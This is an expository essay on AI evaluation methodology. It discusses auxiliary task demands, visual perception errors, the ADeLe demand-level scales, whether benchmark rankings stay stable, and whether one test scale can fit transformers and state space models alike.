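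How a model splits numbers is separate from its architecture, in the sense used here. For example, Koledoye and colleagues gave a transformer and a state space model the same method of splitting text, and two transformers can use different methods. Researchers who compare architectures should therefore keep the method constant, or they may mistake its effects for those of the architecture.

If a test is meant to measure knowledge of arithmetic, regrouping digits is an auxiliary demand. The distinction between knowing arithmetic and regrouping digits matters less to a shop that wants a model to add up invoices, because the model will have to handle the ordinary numbers they contain.

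Researchers disagree about a similar case, in which GPT models did worse than people on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Webb and others replied that solving these puzzles requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models did poorly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can easily look back at the printed alphabet. If this is right, the drop in scores is weak evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy.

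### Digits or pictures?

Beger and colleagues also gave o3, Claude and Gemini the ConceptARC puzzles as images instead of digits, and the models did badly. Mitchell reports that a model sometimes stated the intended rule but couldn't apply it, for example because it misjudged the grid's size. Reading the image was an auxiliary demand in these cases, so a score based only on the final grid would have understated the model's grasp of the rule.

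These were 2025 models, but newer ones still make many visual mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original without tools.

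The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all 18 models' wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model classified the mistakes, but a second one classified nearly the same share, 72%, as visual.

The 73% doesn't measure how often vision causes mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, and 58% of the final questions included an image. Still, other tests have produced similar results. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning from images, misreading or wrongly reconstructing the image was the largest category of error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

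Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models had trouble with different kinds of question. In a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on math and following procedures (76%). The models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on math and procedures (98%). The people worked without calculators, which probably lowered their scores somewhat. The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable, but the reversal was also clear across 19 narrower categories, where human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

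Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon would get every question right on all four tries in 97.5% of the math and procedure question families, compared with 55.1% at low effort. For vision families, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Careful reasoning may help little when the model has misread the picture.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability, because the best ones solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. This standard is generous, since a program that guessed independently among four answers would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Failures on repeated tries of the same question are more informative, and they account for roughly half of the shortfall in consistency. The models therefore seem to have stable blind spots as well as occasional lapses.

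The question about mugs is meant to test whether a system sees the picture correctly, whereas ConceptARC is meant to measure abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) points out that scores on visual benchmarks often combine perception with language, knowledge and reasoning. Giving the same puzzle as both text and an image helps separate perception from reasoning, although the text version can create demands of its own, as the color codes did.

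### Do answer formats hide more ability in smaller models?

A young child may know something but be unable to follow the question or produce the answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether less capable language models have similar trouble. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

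One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, the model had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was more grammatical. In the simpler version, the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Another compared predicting the last word of a passage with answering an explicit question about which word came next. In two others, on number patterns and trick questions, models either wrote their own answers or chose between given ones.

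Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions, using log-odds for right and wrong answers. If a small model gets 90% right on the simpler version and 60% on the demanding one, its gap is about 1.8. If a large model gets 95% and 90%, its gap is about 0.7. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and this effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in every experiment except the one with trick questions. The main exception among the models was the Pythia family, whose gaps were often flat across sizes. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training and found that the simpler tests revealed its abilities earlier.

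Guessing could explain part of this. A model that knows nothing about a trick question will be right half the time if it chooses between two answers, but almost never if it has to write its own. This produces a large gap even when the model has no hidden ability, and the gap will shrink as the model learns. The grammar experiment is better evidence, because both versions are a choice between two sentences. Its effect was weaker ($p = 0.046$), and two of the families showed little change with size. The word-prediction experiment also avoids the problem, since it measured the probability of the correct word, and its effect was clearer.

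StateBench later tested a similar idea by presenting the same problems in six formats, each with five possible answers. When variables never changed, small models were almost perfect on problems that looked like those in RULER, a well-known benchmark of memory for long text, but near chance on the same problems written as changes to spreadsheet cells. Format also affected the 7-billion-parameter models, but less. Guessing can't explain the differences between formats, because it would give 20% in every format. However, the models may have seen more text like RULER's in training, and the experiment changed how the questions looked, not how the models had to answer.

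Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. In 2023 Lampinen gave models a few examples before testing them, and they did as well as people or better.

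Answering 1 or 2 is an auxiliary demand for a linguist who wants to know whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It is closer to the task itself for a company that wants a model to correct students' essays, since a model that can't respond to the question won't be much use. The company could still gain from running both versions of the test, because a model that fails only the more demanding one may need training in following instructions rather than in grammar.

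## Can differently built AI systems share one scale?

The same test can be harder or easier for a state space model than for a transformer, yet people who buy or regulate AI systems usually want one scale for all of them. Whether they can have one depends partly on how they will use it. Setting a pass mark is an especially demanding use, as the following example with invented figures illustrates.

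### A pass mark that doesn't transfer

A company wants an AI system that will succeed at at least half of its warehouse planning jobs. System A solves 70% of the puzzles on a planning test, and in a trial it succeeds at 60% of real jobs, so the company makes 70% the pass mark for the test. System B, which has a different architecture, also scores 70%. The company installs it without a trial, and it succeeds at only 30% of real jobs.

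This could happen if the test and the real work contain different mixtures of jobs:

| Length of description | Share of test | Share of real jobs | A succeeds at | B succeeds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 25% | 75% | 55% | 10% |

On the test, A scores $0.75 \times 75\% + 0.25 \times 55\% = 70\%$ and B scores $0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 70\%$. In real work the weights are reversed, so A scores 60% and B scores 30%.

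If the company had kept separate scores for short and long descriptions, it could have weighted them by the mix of real jobs and predicted B's 30%. But its experience with A gave it little reason to think that length mattered so much.

### Should AI have its own tests?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems and to build new tests for them instead. Researchers would start with behavior in which AI systems differ, propose traits that might explain the differences, and write test items for those traits. They would then give the items to a sample of systems and use factor analysis to see whether the items group together as intended. They would also check whether the scores predict how the systems behave outside the test.

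The argument applies to benchmarks as well as personality questionnaires. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 1,763 are about law and 303 are about chemistry. If training on legal texts raises a model's score on the law questions by 10 percentage points, its total score rises by about 1.3 points. The same improvement in chemistry would add only about 0.2. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that extra legal training makes a model more generally intelligent. If it doesn't, two equally intelligent models can have different expected scores, so MMLU isn't an invariant measure of intelligence. They conclude that nobody can take invariance for granted even between two language models.

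Writing new items doesn't remove this problem. If researchers calibrated a test on hundreds of transformers, a state space model would be outside the calibration population, just as a transformer is outside the population for a human test. Sühr and colleagues recognize that AI may change too fast to define a stable population, and say that researchers might then need methods that don't depend on one. New items don't guarantee useful scores, either. Contreras wrote 300 items specifically for language models, and the scores were very consistent but barely matched how people rated the models' behavior.

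Perhaps the most useful part of the proposal is that a claim about a trait should lead to predictions that could easily fail. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The scores would also correlate if all the benchmarks mainly reflected how much computation developers had used for training. A riskier prediction would be that, of two models trained with the same amount of computation, the one with the higher IntelliBench score will learn an unfamiliar game faster.

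### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid the need for a population by rating the questions in advance. *Nature* published a version in 2026. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared before.

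Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Roughly one person in $10^{\ell-1}$ could solve a question at level $\ell$, which means one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. This rule is very rough. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. The paper suggests that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can solve it by about the age of five.

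The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, using a description of each level with examples. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. After they discussed their larger disagreements, the agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

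To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues calculate its success rate at each level. They leave out questions that are more demanding on some other scale, since a model might fail a level-2 reasoning question because it requires level-5 chemistry. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the system's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

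This ability should depend less on which questions the test includes than an average score does. The Llama model got 62% of the natural science questions right. If an examiner added hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same. Similarly, in the pass-mark example, the company learns more from B's success rates on short and long jobs than from its total.

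The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. Several models have estimated abilities above 5, but the scale has no separate levels there and the battery has few questions that hard. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half of the total weight. The highest estimates therefore depend partly on this choice.

The ADeLe Team argues in a blog post that scales fixed in advance are better suited to AI than factor analysis, which identifies abilities from the differences between systems. If every model in a sample can spell, spelling explains none of the differences between them and won't appear as a factor, though it might have in a sample of models from a few years earlier. The team thinks changing samples of models and narrow sets of benchmarks explain why one study found three factors in language models and another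 found only one.

The team also used the ratings to compare what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what they do measure. By the team's criteria, the two did not overlap for nine of the benchmarks. For instance, the Civil Service Exam benchmark is described as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also draw considerably on many other abilities.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

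Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table gives the chance that a program assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

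| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on new benchmarks, which is good evidence that they capture something general about difficulty. They don't work equally well for every model. On new benchmarks, the figure fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers think such declines happen mainly because the battery covers too few of the possible combinations of demands. They add that it has too few questions hard enough for the strongest models.

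Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so accurate predictions don't establish that the models share a scale. Each predictor could learn its own relationship between demands and success. Suppose one model's success falls sharply as the demand for logical reasoning rises, and another's falls sharply as questions get longer. Their predictors could be equally accurate, even though the same question would be hard for the two models for different reasons. A single predictor trained on transformers would provide stronger evidence if it also accurately predicted a state space model's success.

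The study couldn't provide that evidence. Its 15 models come from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. As far as is publicly known, all of them are transformers.

### Do ratings based on human judgment suit other designs?

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also uses these scales, describes a demand as something a "fully competent solver" must satisfy to answer correctly. But competent solvers can work in different ways. A person finds a number in a printed phone book by using alphabetical order. A transformer can look back at every entry, while a state space model that reads the list before the question must already have stored the right number. No single rating describes how demanding the task is for all three.

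The choice of scales could also hide differences between designs. Zhou and colleagues adapted earlier lists of human abilities, keeping those they thought were informative about machines. They give working memory as an example of a human construct that isn't very insightful for AI. Leaving it out may be reasonable for transformers, but a state space model's fixed-size summary is a kind of working memory, and it limits the model in the phone-book task. The scales for volume and for locating information would capture some of this difficulty. But they might give similar ratings to a long list with the question at the beginning and the same list with the question at the end, and a state space model would probably do much worse on the second.

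Zhou and colleagues can fairly reply that they don't treat human judgment as the final standard. They say that the levels have no ground truth and that a scale must also be judged by how well it predicts success. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, the scales draw on research about animals and machines as well as people, though every such list reflects its makers' culture. If a state space model's success didn't fall as the rated demand rose, that would suggest the scale didn't suit the model, and researchers could add a scale for memory. Researchers can therefore detect when the method fails on a new design, provided that they run the battery on that design and that the battery includes the kind of question on which the method fails.

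Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give the levels a more exact meaning. They define a question's level as

$$L = -\log_B p,$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If $p$ is 1% and $B$ is 10, the level is 2. They estimate $B$ separately for each scale, because one step on a knowledge scale may exclude a different share of people than one step on a reasoning scale. They have results only for particular groups, such as schoolchildren who took international tests, so they ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. After this recalibration, current AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

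Romero and colleagues consider the objection that difficulty may work differently in people and AI. They answer that human and AI errors are correlated once researchers find a good measure of difficulty. For example, models' success on addition and anagram problems falls along a smooth curve as difficulty rises.

This supports a rough common order, since adding ten-digit numbers is harder than adding two-digit numbers for almost anyone. It gives less support for treating two questions at the same level as equally hard. The students and chatbots that took the same chemistry test had similar averages but did very differently on individual questions. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the types of question that were easiest for people even tended to be hardest for models.

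### Are rankings enough?

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) defends benchmarks without requiring them to measure any ability. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that rankings are what benchmarks reliably provide. A model's accuracy can change a great deal from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often stays the same. A developer who only wants to know which of two designs is better may not need to know what the test measures.

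The best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures, was the field's main benchmark in the 2010s. *ImageNot* (2024) tested whether ImageNet's rankings depended on those particular pictures, using a new dataset of about the same size that was otherwise as different as possible. The new dataset had noisy pictures from the web, deliberately arbitrary categories, and no human labels. The main architectures of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on this data, finished in the same order as on ImageNet, so differently built systems can share a ranking across very different tests.

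But all the architectures in that experiment learned from the same data. Sühr and colleagues reply that rankings are stable only under this condition, and cite a 2023 study by Shi and others. Language models usually learn from different data, much of it undisclosed, so a model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Sühr and colleagues add that even in image recognition, models' scores on an original test set are sometimes unrelated to their scores on a new one, and sometimes the models that do better on one do worse on the other.

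Hardt accepts much of this. He compares the problem to choosing between a better student who hasn't prepared for an exam and a worse one who has. He also warns that rankings become less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models on three tasks and adds up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Model A comes first on two tasks and model B on the third, so A wins by 4 to 5. Then two weaker models enter. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth place on that task. A's total is now $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and B's is still $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$, so B wins although neither A nor B has changed.

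Differences between model families also make the rankings less stable. When Zheng and Yang kept only the questions with the least family-related differential item functioning (DIF), many pairs of closely ranked models changed order.

Even a stable ranking wouldn't be enough to set a pass mark. The warehouse company needs to know whether a system will succeed at half of its jobs, and the best available system may not. A pass mark depends on the accuracy figure itself, which Hardt says doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. The ranking can also be wrong if the mixture of tasks changes. If system B improved to 96% on short descriptions, it would score 74.5% on the test and outrank A, but it would still succeed at only 31.5% of real jobs.

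### When does a difference in mechanism matter?

Millière and Rathkopf describe two mistakes people make when judging AI systems by human standards. One is *auxiliary oversight*, which means assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. A system can have the ability and still fail because the test makes extra demands or because the system does too little computation before answering.

An AI system can do badly on a test of an ability it has because one process inside it interferes with another. Nanda and others trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They found that a network could develop a general method while still doing badly on new problems, because answers it had memorized earlier got in the way. Its success rate on new problems rose only after further training had removed the memorized answers. Anyone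 relying on its test scores before then would have missed the general method.

The other mistake is *mechanistic chauvinism*, or dismissing an ability because the system doesn't produce it the way people do. Suppose that a language model learns a method of addition that works for numbers of any length but is unlike the one children learn in school. Millière and Rathkopf say that this model can add, because they judge a method by how general it is rather than by whether it is human. By that standard, a model that looks up answers in a huge table of memorized sums can't add, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table.

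The most reasonable defense of the human standard is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that language models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities. But they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, and think experiments should decide whether a different mechanism amounts to the same ability.

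A difference in mechanism therefore matters to a tester when it predicts different behavior outside the test. A table with every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. To distinguish it from a general method of addition, a test must include numbers outside that range, such as four-digit numbers. The table is good enough for a shop's till that will never receive a number above 999, just as the recaller was good enough for a warehouse with only forty layouts.

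Two general methods may also fail on different problems. A recurrent model and a transformer can both track changes to variables, but one may fail before the other as the changes get more complicated or the problem gets longer. We have much more experience with where human methods fail than with where unfamiliar ones do. This is a good reason to test an unfamiliar system more widely, but not to assume it lacks the ability.

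### Checks that are rarely possible with animals

Researchers can give AI systems of different designs the same training and copy each system before an experiment, which they can't do with a chimpanzee and a child. This allows several checks on whether a test works the same way in each design.

If a transformer and a state space model are trained on the same text, their training data can't explain a gap in their scores. The StateBench experiments described earlier took this approach. To check for invariance, researchers would need many models of each architecture, and could vary their size and amount of training to produce a range of abilities. The main finding of *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), stated in its title, is encouraging. But models can develop in similar ways and still differ on particular test questions.

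The main drawback is cost, which limits most such experiments to small models. Keeping the data fixed also doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because training settings that developers have refined for transformers over many years might handicap another design.

Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to give every model the same training on the type of question in the test before comparing scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that doesn't require practice questions with answers. Before this training, models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. Afterward, the rankings were much more alike. On two benchmarks where the rankings already agreed, they still agreed after the training.

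The increased agreement suggests that unequal familiarity had distorted the original rankings. It doesn't show that the models now differ only in mathematical ability, since model size could also produce consistent rankings. Practice also may not remove a limit that comes from a model's design. If a state space model still can't find a number in a long phone book after plenty of practice, the size of its summary is a likelier explanation than unfamiliarity with the task.

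Practice also changes what the score measures, from how a system behaves when its developer releases it to what the system can learn to do. Researchers can measure both in an AI system by training a copy and leaving the original unchanged.

Borsboom and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test whether a 70% chance of success holds for each person or only across a group, because people remember their earlier attempts at a question. A language model can start each attempt in a new conversation with no record of the others, so researchers can find out whether it fails occasionally on every puzzle or always on the same ones. Two systems that both score 70% may differ in this way, and a company could plan around failures that are always of the same kind.

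**Planting a known ability.** Researchers could train one copy of a model on correct plans for thousands of random warehouses, and another on the same plans in scrambled order. After confirming in a simulator that only the first copy had learned to plan, they would give both copies the planning test. A good test should clearly separate them. The researchers could also train a third copy to memorize plans for layouts that resemble the test puzzles. If it scored as high as the first, a model could do well on the test by memorizing similar layouts.

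This check could test the definition of invariance almost directly, because researchers would have independent evidence that two systems were equal on the construct. Suppose researchers train a transformer and a state space model until each succeeds at 80% of simulated jobs, and the transformer then scores 78% on the written test while the state space model scores 55%. The written test would seem to underestimate the state space model, provided the simulator measures both equally well. A planted ability may also be narrower than one a model picks up from ordinary text, so a test that detects the planted ability could still miss the other kind.

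**Examining the internal computation.** In the modular addition experiments, researchers could find a general method inside the network before it was evident in the network's answers. Similar analysis could show that a model with a perfect score is using a lookup table. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining such work with behavioral experiments. But a method found inside a model may not be the one that produces its answers. Zhong and others found that a single trained network can contain several methods for the same task, which may interfere with one another. Large language models are also much harder to analyze than these small networks, and a technique that depends on how transformers look back at earlier text may have no direct counterpart in a state space model.

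The warehouse company could more simply try system B on some real jobs before relying on the pass mark. If it gave each system 50 jobs, it would expect about 30 successes from A and 15 from B. That gap of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so the company would be very unlikely to miss the difference. A developer testing for dangerous abilities can't do the same, because it can't let a model attack a real power grid. It has to simulate the attack, and the simulation may also make different demands on differently built systems.
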